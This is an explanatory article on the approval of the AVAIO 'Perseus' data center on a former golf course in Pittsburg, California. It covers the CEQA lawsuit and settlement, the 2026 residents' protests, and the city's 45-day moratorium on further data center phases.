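# Pittsburg, California's 45-day data center moratorium and the protests around it

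## The city, the golf course and how California cities approve data centers

On 26 October 2026 the city council of Pittsburg, California, voted unanimously to stop approving new data centers for 45 days. Such a moratorium temporarily bans one type of land use while a city works out new rules for it. Quintana (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium amidst heated pushback*, described Pittsburg as the latest Bay Area city to take this step. Residents came to the contentious special meeting to demand that the council halt Perseus, a three-story data center that the Connecticut developer AVAIO Digital plans to build on a closed municipal golf course. Hughes (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium on data centers amid public backlash*, reported that the moratorium covers only future phases of data center construction. It does not affect Perseus, which the city had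 already approved.

### The city

Pittsburg is in northeastern Contra Costa County, on the Sacramento-San Joaquin River Delta, about 40 miles from San Francisco. It had roughly 76,000 residents in the 2020 census. Voters elect the five council members at large to staggered four-year terms, according to the City of Pittsburg. A hired city manager runs the administration.

Pittsburg grew through coal mining and steelmaking, and took its name from the steel city in Pennsylvania. Much of that industry is gone. U.S. Steel closed a mill that had employed generations of local families, and Corteva Agriscience, a Dow Chemical spinoff, also ended production in the city, CoStar News reported in *Developers look to new frontiers for data centers in the home region of AI* (2025). People kept moving in because housing was cheaper than further west, but Jordan Davis, the city's economic development director,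 told CoStar News that "it's a lot tougher for people to find jobs in their hometown."

The closures also hurt the city's finances. In the City of Pittsburg's *Proposed Annual Budget FY 2024-25*, staff projected a 6.56% drop in sales tax revenue after the loss of several businesses. The next year's general fund budget was $62.8 million with a projected deficit, according to Briefly's *Pittsburg approves $62 million general fund budget*, an aggregator's digest and a weaker source than the city's own budget documents. In a June 2026 email to a resident, published by the local news site Contra Costa News, Davis wrote that Pittsburg does not bring in sales and property taxes the way other cities do, and that a lack of money holds up most of the projects it wants. In the same email, Davis called the data center an advantage for the city, unlike Keller Canyon, the landfill on its outskirts.

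### Data centers and the search for power

A data center is a building full of computer servers, storage systems and networking equipment. Developers usually describe its size by the most electricity it can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts, because electricity limits what it can do more than floor space does. A megawatt is a million watts, about what a thousand microwave ovens draw running at once. AVAIO plans a 92-megawatt data center, Perseus, in a 347,740-square-foot building, according to CommercialSearch's *$800M Data Center Campus Gets Green Light* (2024). The plans also include a substation, a switching station for the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and 37 diesel backup generators, according to California Energy Commission records.

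Companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of processors, which need a great deal of power. Ordinary data storage is growing too. CoStar News cited a forecast by the property firm JLL that 2025 would be another record year for data center financing, with about $170 billion in assets involved. Much of the Bay Area's demand for data centers had gone to Santa Clara, a Silicon Valley city with more than 50 data centers on less than 20 square miles. They use about 60% of the city's electricity. Manuel Pineda, who ran Santa Clara's electric utility, warned the city council in 2024 that the utility could not supply every data center that developers were applying to build.

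Santa Clara had drawn those companies partly because it owns its utility and sells power for much less than PG&E does. Pittsburg also has a public utility, the Pittsburg Power Company, and CoStar News reported that AVAIO picked the city for that reason. AVAIO expects rates there to be similar to Santa Clara's. High-voltage transmission lines run beside the golf course, and CommercialSearch counted seven that the project could use. A developer would struggle to find another large vacant site in the region next to that much transmission capacity, in a city with its own utility and a shortage of employers.

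### From golf course to technology park

The land was once part of the US Army's rifle range at Camp Stoneman. The federal government gave it to the city in 1947, Data Center Dynamics reported, and a golf course opened there the same year. By 2018 a private company was running the Delta View course on a lease from the city.

That winter the operator pulled out, and the course was due to close on 1 March 2018. The general manager refused to comment, while members blamed bad management or a fear of drought, according to Club + Resort Business' *Delta View GC to Close March 1*. Joe Sbranti, then city manager, pointed to golf's falling popularity and to large expenses coming due. Three other courses in the area had closed since 2015. Sbranti denied a rumor that the city was selling the course to a housing developer. The city still hoped for golf there, as Cal Golf News' *Delta View Golf Course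 in Pittsburg closes* also recorded, and Sbranti told reporters, "We're trying to keep it alive, if that's possible."

The hope lasted about ten weeks, until Contra Costa News reported in a headline on 8 May 2018 that the council had opted to close the course permanently "in Favor of Economic Opportunities." In a second headline, on 7 June, it reported that the council was starting the process for a 100-acre technology park. Club + Resort Business reported that the council voted unanimously to sell 75 to 100 of the 175 acres to a developer, although a public poll had found that most residents wanted to keep a golf course or build a multi-sport recreation center. So the council knew it was going against the poll in 2018, six years before it approved a data center. The later planning steps on the site all follow from that decision.

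John DeLacio, a principal at AVAIO, told the council in June 2026 that half of the property was going to sports fields and half to economic development. But *Pittsburg Premier Fields*, an entry in CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental filings, describes only three turf fields on about 18 acres, roughly a tenth of the old course.

City officials first gave Energy Delivery Solutions exclusive negotiating rights, and the two sides agreed on a price and a timetable. AVAIO then bought the company, which temporarily stalled the deal. In July 2022 the council voted 4-0, with Mayor Holland Barrett White absent, to sell 101.7 acres to an AVAIO subsidiary, Pittsburg Land Holdings, for $16.7 million. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that AVAIO planned a technology park and a data center on the land, so the purpose was publicly known. AVAIO had not disclosed how many data centers it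 would build or how big they would be.

### The terms of the sale

AVAIO did not pay in 2022. The city sold it the property, deferred the payment and charged interest in the meantime, an arrangement Davis called a "seller-backed loan" in a June 2026 email. Davis thought the word "loan" was misleading because no public money went to AVAIO. AVAIO owes the interest regardless of what happens to the project.

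Davis gave three reasons for the arrangement. AVAIO was spending heavily on studies and applications and wanted some control of the site before it spent more. The city did not want to lose the land to a developer whose project might fail its environmental review or a council vote, so the documents give the city the option of taking the land back. The Surplus Land Act, a state law on how public agencies dispose of property they no longer need, also set a deadline for completing the sale. AVAIO makes no monthly payments and must pay the whole price by a deadline or give up the purchase.

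The price has fallen since 2022. Davis put it at about $10.5 million in the email, without explaining the cut. A smaller parcel might account for some of it, since the technology park covers 76 acres and the council had voted on 101.7. But at the 2022 price per acre, 76 acres would still cost about $12.5 million, so something else must have changed too.

Sources conflict on whether the sale has closed. Trade publications wrote in 2022 that AVAIO had acquired the land. In its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate*, the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that sued the city in December 2024, named AVAIO's companies as the owners, but only "on information and belief," the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. Davis wrote that the city had sold the property, but a little later wrote that AVAIO must pay in full "very soon" if it wants to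 complete the purchase. Most likely, AVAIO already had control of the land in June 2026 but still owed the price. It is unclear whether it has paid since then. If AVAIO failed to pay, the city could recover the site without changing any planning approvals.

### The order of approvals

A large project in California needs a series of approvals. Elected officials first decide, after public hearings, what kind of development to allow on the land. City staff then grant most of the approvals for the building itself.

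The general plan, which state law requires every city to have, is the top-level policy on what may go where in the city. The appointed planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then the council holds its own hearing and decides. Pittsburg began work on its current plan in 2018 and spent more than five and a half years on outreach, workshops and environmental review, according to the City of Pittsburg. Its last full update dated from 2001. The new plan changed the golf course's designation from "Park" to "Employment Center Industrial," as the council had directed in 2018, according to the *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan* filing on CEQAnet. Residents had years to object, but they would have had to notice one changed label on a map of the whole city.

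Zoning turns the general plan into binding rules for each parcel, covering permitted uses, building height and distance from the street. State law requires zoning to agree with the plan, so a change in the plan usually leads to a change in zoning. The council makes that change by ordinance after the planning commission holds a hearing. Pittsburg rezoned the golf course from open space to limited industrial, and then to a "Planned Development" district.

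A specific plan sets detailed rules for one area, and a council adopts it in the same way as a general plan. The Pittsburg Technology Park plan covers 76 acres in three phases. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Availability and Notice of Completion* (2024) lists data centers among the plan's permitted uses, along with offices, medical testing, light manufacturing and warehouses. Once the plan is in force, according to the same notice, a city official called the zoning administrator decides whether each proposed building fits it. A data center on this land therefore does not ordinarily go back to the council.

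The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires an agency to determine whether a project could significantly harm the environment before approving it. If it could, the agency prepares an environmental impact report (EIR). The public can comment on what the report should study at a scoping meeting, and again when the draft comes out. The agency answers the comments in a final version, which the body deciding on the project must certify before approving it. The city held two scoping meetings for the technology park on 14 March 2024, online at 11 a.m. and at City Hall at 6 p.m., as announced in the City of Pittsburg's *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan* (2024). A 45-day comment period on the draft followed that summer, with two more meetings.

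That report was a "program" EIR, covering the plan for the whole area. It treated a data center as the assumed use of the first phase but allowed for another. The California Energy Commission reviewed Perseus itself, because the state regulates power plants above a certain size and counts a large bank of backup generators as one. The threshold is 49 megawatts, according to the city's notice. AVAIO applied for an exemption open to smaller plants, and the commission wrote a mitigated negative declaration, which is shorter than an EIR. An agency uses this form when it concludes that required measures will reduce every significant effect to an acceptable level.

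A developer also needs a subdivision map to divide the land into lots. AVAIO's map, which had 12 lots, was a vesting tentative map, a type that protects its holder against later changes in the city's rules. The planning commission advised on the map and the city council decided. Councils often take several of these decisions together. Pittsburg's council considered the environmental report, the map, the rezoning and the specific plan at a single evening hearing on 4 November 2024, for which the City of Pittsburg (2024) had published a notice.

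Design review comes next. It is the first step at which the city rules on a particular building's layout, architecture and landscaping. In Pittsburg, the zoning administrator makes the decision. The hearing for Perseus took place on Thursday, 11 December 2025, at 1:30 p.m., in a first-floor conference room at City Hall. The municipal code required the city to notify property owners within at least 300 feet of the site, and the city also wrote to people who had asked for notices, according to the City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025). The nearest junior high school is 640 feet away, more than twice the minimum notice distance, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's petition. Anyone who later sues may be limited to issues that someone raised at the hearing or in writing beforehand.

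Building permits are the last step. Staff check the engineering drawings against the building code, and the county fire district reviews the fire suppression system. There is no public hearing, and staff have little discretion to refuse plans that meet the code. Perseus had reached this stage by August 2026, when City Manager Darin Gale said it was approved but needed more permits, according to KQED's *‘They’ve Been Very Quiet’*.

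Residents and the city later argued over whether this process had given people a fair chance to object. City officials say they met every legal requirement for public notice and did more than the minimum. Amhari Perkins, who started the petition against Perseus, told KQED that residents were never properly notified and that the name "Pittsburg Technology Park" was misleading. The two accounts are compatible. The city held the hearings, but the evening sessions before elected officials dealt with a technology park in which a data center was one of many permitted uses. The hearing on the building itself took place before one official on a weekday afternoon. Gale has since made a concession on the name, and the city now calls it the AVAIO Data Center Project.

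## The approvals, the lawsuit and the settlement, 2024 to 2025

Pittsburg approved Perseus in two steps. In November 2024 the city council set rules for the land that allow a data center. Thirteen months later a single city official approved the building, three days after the state's energy regulator had exempted its backup generators from state licensing. Press accounts usually date the approval to November 2024. Contra Costa News' *Residents Blast Pittsburg City Council Over Data Center Approval* (2026) dates it to a 5-0 council vote that month, and the city's web portal, *AVAIO Data Center*, gives the same date.

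| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | City council | Certified the EIR, approved the vesting tentative map, took a first vote on the rezoning and specific plan |
| 18 November 2024 | City council | Took the final vote on the rezoning and specific plan (most likely) |
| 8 December 2025 | California Energy Commission | Exempted the backup generators |
| 11 December 2025 | Zoning administrator | Approved the design of the building |
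| 12 February 2026 | Zoning administrator | Approved changes to the power line and site layout |

### What the council approved

On 4 November 2024 the council unanimously passed Resolution 24-14560, which certified the EIR, adopted the findings that CEQA requires and a program for monitoring the mitigation measures, and approved AVAIO's vesting tentative map. The council put the rezoning and the specific plan in an ordinance, a local law that California councils normally vote on twice. It took only the first vote that evening, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Joint Ex Parte Application for Stay Pending Settlement*, a 2025 court filing.

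The second vote most likely came on 18 November. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2024) contains two nearly identical filings, one listing 4 November as the approval date and the other 18 November. The later filing doesn't specify the step, but the timing fits a second reading, and the zoning has since had an ordinance number, 24-1527.

These votes covered all 76 acres and about 1.1 million square feet of building. Phase I is a 347,000-square-foot building on 22 acres north of the Contra Costa Canal. Phases II and III, south of the canal, are 368,551 and 392,567 square feet. The council did not commit any phase to a particular use. The City of Pittsburg's *Final Environmental Impact Report* (EIR) only assumed that Phase I would be a data center, and it called Perseus "one potential project." The city left the study of Perseus itself to the Energy Commission, according to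 CEQAnet's *SCH Number 2024030184*, so the council voted before anyone had finished such a study. The EIR did estimate the data center's water use and generator emissions.

Under the draft specific plan, the zoning administrator would approve qualifying buildings "without public notice and without the need to hold a public hearing." Three days before the vote, *Pittsburg Technology Park and Specific Plan* (Funderburg, 2024), a memo to the council, proposed striking those words to match the municipal code. John Funderburg, an assistant director in the city's development department, called the edits "non-substantive," but they clarified whether the public would get a hearing on Perseus.

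The draft still said that the administrator "shall approve" an application that meets the development standards, has the infrastructure it needs and proposes a permitted use. An administrator could reject a data center for exceeding a height limit, for example, but not because neighbors opposed it. Anyone unhappy with the decision could appeal to the planning commission. This is the best argument for the November 2024 date, because the city gave up most of its discretion to reject data centers with that vote.

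The city also found that the technology park would have no significant effect on the environment once AVAIO carried out the mitigation measures. It therefore did not adopt a "statement of overriding considerations," the explanation that CEQA requires when an agency approves a project despite significant harm it can't avoid. Jordan Davis, the economic development director, defended the finding in the June 2026 email published in Contra Costa News' *Pittsburg Launches Webpage on AVAIO Data Center* (2026). Davis wrote that the measures are binding and that the city must verify each one.

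### The lawsuit

The Center for Biological Diversity had objected to the EIR four times before the council approved it, twice in writing and twice at hearings. On 2 December 2024 it sued the city and the council in Contra Costa County Superior Court, as case N24-2162, and named AVAIO's companies as interested parties. The deadline was three days away, because opponents have 30 days to sue under CEQA after a city files its notice of approval, and Pittsburg had filed on 5 November. The center asked for a writ of mandate, a court order that would force the city to cancel the EIR and every approval that rested on it, as well as an injunction against construction and its legal fees.

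The final EIR came out on 30 August, eleven days after the comment period closed, and the council approved the data center more than two months later. The Center objected to the speed of the final EIR, in which the city had changed very little. Data Center Dynamics' *Lawsuit seeks to block planned data center in Pittsburg, California* mistakenly reported that the approval came eleven days after the draft EIR process ended.

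Many of the Center's claims were about warehouses. It first argued that the EIR misdescribed the project, because the zoning allows distribution warehouses in any phase but the city had based its conclusions on a data center that it repeatedly called speculative. The Center also said the city had left out construction traffic and the thousands of daily truck trips that a distribution warehouse could generate. Much of its water quality claim also rested on the possible warehouse use, citing vehicle toxins and runoff entering the canal. It added that the city was relying on a stormwater plan nobody had written yet. The Center also accused the city of "piecemealing," or dividing one project into several reviews, which CEQA forbids because each part can look harmless alone.

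Other claims bore directly on Perseus:

- On water supply, the Center argued that the city had not assessed how much a data center would need, had relied on records from normal years and had ignored climate change.
- On noise, it argued that the city had put off both the analysis and the remedies until someone proposed a building, and had contradicted itself along the way.
- On greenhouse gases, it argued that the city had left out some emissions, including the carbon that the grassland would no longer store, and had judged the rest against a threshold that the state's air regulator intended for housing and mixed-use projects.
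- On air quality, it argued that the city had never determined whether pollution would exceed the legal threshold, and had neglected the people most exposed.

The air quality claim was probably the Center's best. The Center quoted the city's admission in the EIR that "a guarantee cannot be made" that emissions from the site would stay under the thresholds for ozone and particulate matter. Contra Costa County already fails to meet the standards for both. The admission is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant effect, though the city could have answered that a program-level study can't determine the emissions of buildings that haven't been designed.

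The Center stressed how close people would be. Measuring from the edge of the 76-acre site, it put homes right next door, a proposed park 80 feet away and a church 200 feet away. Davis measured from the data center and put the nearest residential property line more than 400 feet away. Both can be right, but Davis's figure is more useful for assessing noise from Perseus.

The Center argued that the city had understated the harm to the California red-legged frog, the western pond turtle and three species of hawk and kite. The site adjoins one of the few places where animals can cross the canal between the hills and the bay. The Center also argued that the project would raise the risk of wildfire ignition, and said that 11.4 acres of the site were in a "High" fire hazard zone and about 5.2 in a "Very High" one. According to Davis, the EIR put no land in the "Very High" category and only a small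 corner outside Phase I in the "High" one. The two sides may have used different maps.

The remaining claims were more procedural. The Center said that the city had not counted the combined effect of other projects nearby and had dismissed comments without giving specific reasons. In a separate cause of action, it argued that the council's findings had too little evidence behind them and did not show how the council got from the facts to its conclusions.

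AVAIO and the city settled without admitting fault, and no judge ruled on the dispute, so the case did not establish whether the EIR was lawful.

### The settlement

Lawyers for all sides asked the court to pause the case in a joint request dated 11 December 2025, which the Center filed on 16 December with the agreement attached. In the agreement, the parties, including the city, named AVAIO's subsidiary Pittsburg Data Hub, LLC as the owner of the land. This is stronger evidence that the land changed hands than the Center's earlier allegation, but it does not show whether AVAIO has paid.

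**Efficiency.** AVAIO must build Perseus to the latest LEED Certified standard, a private rating for green buildings, and must reach an average power usage effectiveness of "at least 1.27." This figure is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. At 1.27, every 100 watts of computing needs another 27 watts for cooling, lighting and losses. Lower is better, so "at least 1.27" read literally sets no limit on waste, though the parties presumably meant 1.27 or lower.

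AVAIO must put solar panels over 90% of the free roof area and 90% of the parking spaces, with exceptions for shade, safety and space that other equipment needs. The panels won't supply much of the building's power. If the three floors are equal in area, the roof is about 116,000 square feet. At 14 watts per square foot, a figure the agreement uses for sizing, the required minimum for the roof would be at most about 1.6 megawatts, while Perseus could draw 92 megawatts.

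**Electricity supply.** The owner or its customer must join a program for 100% carbon-free electricity or buy renewable energy credits, which are certificates for renewable power generated by someone else, and must report to the city's utility every year. The Center for Biological Diversity described this as a commitment to 100% renewable energy in its press release *Agreement Secures Renewable Energy, Recycled Water for California Data Center* (2025), but the option of buying credits makes it weaker than that sounds. This is also the only environmental promise that the Center can't enforce through the agreement. It can be enforced only through the city's monitoring program.

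During construction, diesel machines above 75 horsepower and generators must be zero-emission or have engines that meet California's Tier IV standard. Once grading ends or the site has grid power, the rule extends to smaller diesel machines. The city may grant an exemption if at least two equipment operators in the area confirm that they can't supply a compliant machine and AVAIO offsets the pollution elsewhere. The Center's press release mentioned "zero-emission construction equipment," but the rule also allows Tier IV engines, which can burn diesel. AVAIO must also limit idling to two minutes, recycle or reuse 65% of nonhazardous construction waste and follow the regional air district's practices for controlling dust.

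The settlement requires the data center to use only recycled water for cooling and landscaping unless the utility can't deliver enough. Biologists must look for western pond turtles no more than 24 hours before work starts, and must survey for burrowing owls on the site and within 1,625 feet of it. AVAIO had already submitted the dust and wildlife measures to the Energy Commission in February 2024, and the city had assumed in the EIR that the project would use recycled water, so these terms mostly let the Center enforce measures that were already planned.

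To reduce noise, AVAIO must install acoustic louvers, insulated panels around the generators, and quieter fans and screening on the roof. The agreement sets no decibel limit of its own, so the city's noise code still determines whether these measures are sufficient.

Under the settlement, AVAIO must pay $750,000 to a foundation that the Center picks. The foundation will pass the money to Open Opportunities, a nonprofit, for sustainability planning and climate resilience projects, with priority for disadvantaged communities in Pittsburg. Half is due within 90 days of the first building permit and the rest within 90 days of the first certificate of occupancy, so if AVAIO never builds, it owes nothing. The total is less than 0.1% of the project's cost, which the trade press has put at $800 million.

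At least 25 parking spaces in Phase I must have wiring for electric vehicle chargers, and 15 of them must have working chargers when construction ends.

City staff agreed to recommend a resolution requiring a new environmental impact report before the city approves any warehouse or logistics center that needs a discretionary permit. The city could not rely on the conclusions of the 2024 report. AVAIO would also have to meet conditions such as using zero-emission cargo equipment, installing air filtration and running a truck fleet that is at least a quarter zero-emission.

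The settlement's promise of a new EIR does not cover data centers, although the Center's press release described separate environmental review more broadly, "for future phases of the project." Under the settlement, AVAIO could propose a second data center for Phase II or III without triggering the warehouse resolution, a possibility the council would address in October 2026. Ordinary CEQA rules would still apply, as would the Energy Commission's review if the generators were large enough.

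In return, the Center for Biological Diversity released its claims over the 2024 approvals, agreed to pay its own legal costs and promised not to oppose Perseus. The agreement bars the Center from objecting to the data center in any proceeding, including referendums, ballot initiatives and moratoriums, and from paying for anyone else to object or urging its members to do so. The Center may still oppose Phases II and III, substantial changes to the project and general rules such as air quality regulations. Its promise lasts as long as AVAIO substantially complies. If a court found the Center in serious breach, AVAIO and the city could drop their remaining obligations.

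The settlement took the Center, the best-equipped opponent of Perseus, out of the dispute six months before residents filled the council chamber. The Center's individual members remain free to protest. Residents have no rights under the agreement because it bars third parties from enforcing it. If AVAIO skimped on noise control, neighbors would have to persuade the city or the Center to act.

Under section 1.4, nothing in the settlement will "abrogate or impair the City's exercise of its police power," which is a local government's general authority to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. Cities rely on this power for zoning and moratoriums. The clause is in a passage about what happens if the council rejects the warehouse resolution, so its first purpose was probably to avoid binding the council's vote. But its wording is broader, so the city could not cite the settlement as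 the reason it was unable to pass a moratorium. The limits on what a moratorium could do to Perseus come from state law.

Under the agreement, the parties asked the court to pause the lawsuit until the council had adopted the warehouse resolution and the city had approved Perseus with the settlement's measures in its monitoring program. The periods for legal challenges then had to expire, which would take 91 days for the resolution and 31 for the building. After that, AVAIO or the city would notify the Center, which would have 15 days to request dismissal "with prejudice," meaning that it could not bring the same claims again. If the council never adopted the resolution, the agreement would be void.

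It is unclear whether the case has formally ended. In April 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Center for Biological Diversity v. City of Pittsburg* still listed the request for a pause as the current status, and no record of a dismissal has surfaced since. The database can lag behind the court, so this is weak evidence that the case is still open. In practice the Center has stopped pursuing the suit, and by June 2026 Davis was treating the settlement as final.

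### The generators and the building

When AVAIO Digital publicized the council's vote, it said construction would begin in 2025. It could not have kept to that schedule even without the lawsuit, because the Energy Commission did not decide on the backup generators until December 2025.

AVAIO needed a small power plant exemption, which lets the developer of a plant between 50 and 100 megawatts seek local permits instead of a state license. To grant one, the California Energy Commission must find that the plant will cause no substantial harm to the environment or to energy resources. AVAIO proposed 37 generators of 3 megawatts each, according to the commission. Their combined capacity was 111 megawatts, which is over the limit, but the commission listed the plant at 92 megawatts, the most electricity the building would need in an outage.

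The exemption concerns the generators, but the California Energy Commission studied them and the data center as one project, according to its *Notice of Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration*. The commission published a draft of the study on 14 October 2025 and a final version on 21 November, then approved the exemption on 8 December.

The next day, AVAIO Digital (2025) announced that the commission had given "final approval" to a 76-acre, 99-megawatt data center development. The exemption covered only a 22-acre site and 92 megawatts of backup power, and it moved the decision on whether to approve the project to the city. AVAIO also described all 76 acres as a data center development, although Phases II and III officially have no settled use.

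At the afternoon hearing on 11 December, the city's zoning administrator approved the design of the building in Resolution No. 445, certified the commission's study and adopted a monitoring program. The hearing was public, and residents could have spoken at it. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2025) records that the approval covered the generators and electrical equipment as well as the building.

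The city had posted the hearing on its news page six days earlier (City of Pittsburg, *Public Notices*, 2025), before the commission had voted on the study that the administrator was going to rely on. It had advertised the council's 2024 hearing more widely, with a newspaper notice at least ten days ahead, copies at City Hall and the library, and a message to Nextdoor subscribers in adjacent neighborhoods, according to the city.

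Two months later, on 12 February 2026, the zoning administrator held another hearing and let AVAIO connect to a different PG&E transmission line and rearrange the site to make room for new wetlands. The regional water board required the wetlands to compensate for damage to existing ones. The administrator also adopted an updated monitoring program, according to the City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2026). The update may include the settlement's measures, although the notice lists only the power line and the wetlands as changes to the project.

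State wildlife officials then signed an agreement allowing AVAIO to clear and grade land and fill seasonal wetlands on the site. CEQAnet's *Pittsburg Data Hub Project (Lake or Streambed Alteration Agreement No. EPIMS-CCA-60813-R3)* (2026) shows that the state posted its notice on 21 August 2026, after thousands of residents had signed a petition against the project.

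## The residents' campaign, June to October 2026

Many of the residents who came to the city council on 15 June 2026 to oppose Perseus said they had learned of it only a few weeks earlier. By then, 19 months had passed since the council's vote and six months since the city approved the building's design.

### Nextdoor and the petition

Mark Linde, a 68-year-old lifelong resident, spent the weeks before the meeting organizing opponents on the neighborhood social network Nextdoor. According to Local News Matters, he had followed the plans since 2018 and had gone to many meetings to complain that residents had too little say.

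Most of the others learned about the project through social media. Keesha Johnson, a homeowner, looked it up after seeing the word "hyperscale," the industry's term for the largest data centers, on Nextdoor. *East Bay Official Says She's Gotten Death Threats* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes her telling the television station KPIX, "Well, I thought I knew what a business park was." Amhari Perkins, a mother of two, found out from a council member's Facebook post, then learned that neighbors hadn't known either. Perkins, whose daughter goes to school near the site, told KQED that she had trouble sleeping and kept wondering who else knew.

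On 9 June Perkins started a Change.org petition, *Stop the data center from coming to Pittsburg CA*. It had 1,651 signatures the next day, nearly 10,000 by 14 June and 14,008 just after the council meeting. The last figure equals about 18% of Pittsburg's population, but people can sign from anywhere, and some speakers at the meeting came from Concord, Martinez and Walnut Creek. The petition's growth is good evidence of how fast the news spread, but its total is a poor measure of what share of the city opposed the project.

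The text of the petition is milder than its title. Perkins acknowledged that the project had gone through environmental review, but listed remaining worries about noise, the building's appearance, strain on infrastructure and energy use. Her main argument was that a data center would keep the city from using the old golf course for anything else. She wanted parks, small businesses, restaurants and gathering places there. In the petition, she asked the city to halt the project and consider other uses, but didn't address how it could take back an approval it had already given.

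Perkins then formed the Stop Pittsburg Data Center coalition, which urged people to speak at council meetings. Pauline Johnson, a member, told KQED that the group wasn't entirely against AI or data centers, but that many such projects go to communities with limited resources rather than high-income places like Walnut Creek or Danville.

### The council meeting of 15 June

Contra Costa News put the crowd at more than 200 people, Local News Matters at more than 300, and KPIX at about 400. More than 100 people spoke, for up to 90 seconds each, and public comment reportedly lasted between two and a half and three hours. The speakers included teachers and leaders from the Pittsburg school district, parents, and members of Indivisible Resisters Contra Costa, a progressive activist group.

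Mayor Dionne Adams opened by calling residents' questions reasonable. The council could not answer them that night because residents spoke during general public comment, and California's open-meeting law largely bars council members from discussing matters that aren't on the agenda. Several speakers accused the members of staring blankly and not looking at the people addressing them. Christina Webster, 19, objected to the loss of grassland and told the council, "You are public servants. Serve the public!"

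Some speakers relied on figures for data centers in general. Sonia Karem said that the centers need millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, according to KTVU's *Pittsburg controversy over data center on old Delta View Golf Course*, but the city's estimate for Perseus is far lower. Mike Burkholder, the publisher of Contra Costa News, later complained that commenters had been describing projects in other states, which was a fair criticism of the claims about water. Other objections were specific to Pittsburg. Miguel Alvarado, speaking through a translator, said that AVAIO would probably bring in outside workers, that traffic would get worse and that the project would endanger children at the nearby junior high school. He proposed moving such projects to Lafayette or Walnut Creek, two wealthier cities in the same county.

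John DeLacio, the AVAIO principal, tried to make the company's case. He thanked the council and staff as "great partners" and described more than six years of planning and community input. He argued that the environmental review had brought every impact below the level that counts as significant, and that the data center would run on recycled water and carbon-free electricity without affecting residents. The crowd made it hard for him to continue, and Adams called a recess. The meeting video cuts off before the end of his remarks.

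Tim Sbranti, executive director of the Contra Costa Building and Construction Trades Council, a group of construction unions, gave the fullest defense of the project. (Joe Sbranti, the city manager who dealt with the golf course closure in 2018, is a different person.) Tim Sbranti told the city council that union members were "fully behind this project" and that public agencies had already examined every concern raised that evening. He named about a dozen agencies, including the county health department, the regional air district, the state water board, the Army Corps of Engineers and the California Energy Commission, and challenged anyone to find a project with as much review. He also urged the city to publish the results of those reviews.

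Sbranti's list is a decent answer to the charge that nobody had checked the project for harm. It doesn't address the complaint that residents hadn't heard about the project, since an agency can study a permit application for years without the neighbors noticing. Some of the review also came too late to inform the council's decision, because the Energy Commission finished its study more than a year after the vote. The unions have an obvious interest in a construction project of this size, but that doesn't make Sbranti wrong about the reviews.

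Later in the evening, Vice Mayor Angelica Lopez scolded the audience, saying, "Y'all being rude as hell." The meeting video also recorded what Contra Costa News described as an apparent death threat against her. Four days later, in an editorial, Contra Costa News' *Threats and Intimidation Have No Place at City Hall* (2026), Burkholder wrote that Lopez had misjudged the audience but was right that dozens of people had behaved badly. He also rejected online rumors that council members lived outside Pittsburg and were getting rich from their seats. He wrote that all five live in the city and that the job pays $500 a month.

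Between them, the speakers made several concrete demands:

- The council should reconsider Perseus, and use the land for housing or some other kind of economic development.
- It should adopt a two-year moratorium.
- A citizens' committee should oversee the protection of endangered wildlife and the spending of the $750,000 that AVAIO had promised in its settlement with the Center for Biological Diversity.
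- The city should put up a four-by-eight-foot sign on any property where someone proposes a project, as real estate agents do with houses for sale.
- The planning commission and the council should decide on such buildings in open session, in place of the zoning administrator.

News accounts differ on what the requested moratorium would cover. Local News Matters reported that Linde asked for a two-year pause on the data center development, which would presumably include Perseus. Contra Costa News reported a request to pause Phases II and III of the technology park. A pause on only the later phases was much easier for the council to grant, and in October it granted a short one. That pause could not satisfy people who had signed a petition to stop Perseus.

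When the comments ended, Adams said the city would follow up but gave no date. Given the chance to request items for future agendas, no council member asked for a moratorium or another meeting on data centers. Residents promised to return to every council meeting and to change the council's membership in the November election.

### A county with a history of fighting polluters

Contra Costa County has had heavy industry for generations, and residents have fought its pollution for decades. In KQED's *‘In the Shadow of a Refinery’*, published in November 2026, activists described opposing data centers as a similar fight. The article cited the Chevron refinery in Richmond and the steel mill and power plant in Pittsburg, and placed the county's cities at the forefront of the Bay Area's opposition to data centers. Oakley, a few miles east of Pittsburg, had adopted the region's first moratorium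 in April.

This history helps explain why speakers kept naming richer towns. People in the county's industrial cities have long complained that they get the facilities other places won't accept. Johnson's comparison with Walnut Creek and Danville and Alvarado's proposal to send the projects to Lafayette both express that complaint.

City officials feel the same grievance. In the email to a resident that Contra Costa News published in June, Jordan Davis, the economic development director, complained that Pittsburg has to "shoulder" some things for richer communities, such as detox centers. But he didn't think a data center was one of those burdens. He argued that environmental regulations had helped drive U.S. Steel and Corteva out of town, and that the same regulations would now force AVAIO to keep its promises on noise and water. Davis saw the data center as a cleaner and more tightly regulated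 replacement for the taxpayers the city had lost, while residents thought it was another industrial facility in a city that had already hosted plenty of them.

The link to earlier campaigns may be limited, though. Perkins's petition doesn't mention the refinery, the steel mill or anyone's health. It reads mostly as an argument about how to use a large piece of open land in the middle of a city, and little of that argument depends on Pittsburg's industrial history.

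### The city's outreach

Burkholder, the publisher of Contra Costa News, had criticized the city's communications before the meeting. In an editorial on 14 June, he said the city was communicating through social media graphics and short videos that linked to longer ones, and called its response "dismissive, defensive, and tone-deaf." He listed basic questions for the city to answer, such as what kind of data center Perseus would be and what would happen if neighbors had trouble with their water. He also suggested that the council consider a temporary moratorium on future applications, four months before it adopted one.

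The city changed course the day after the meeting. In a statement printed by Contra Costa News (2026), it promised a workshop on data centers at a regular council meeting, where the public could speak and the council could give direction to staff. The city said it would post and email the agenda ten days ahead and announce the meeting on social media. It attributed the decision to the mayor and council, although none of them had asked for such a meeting the night before.

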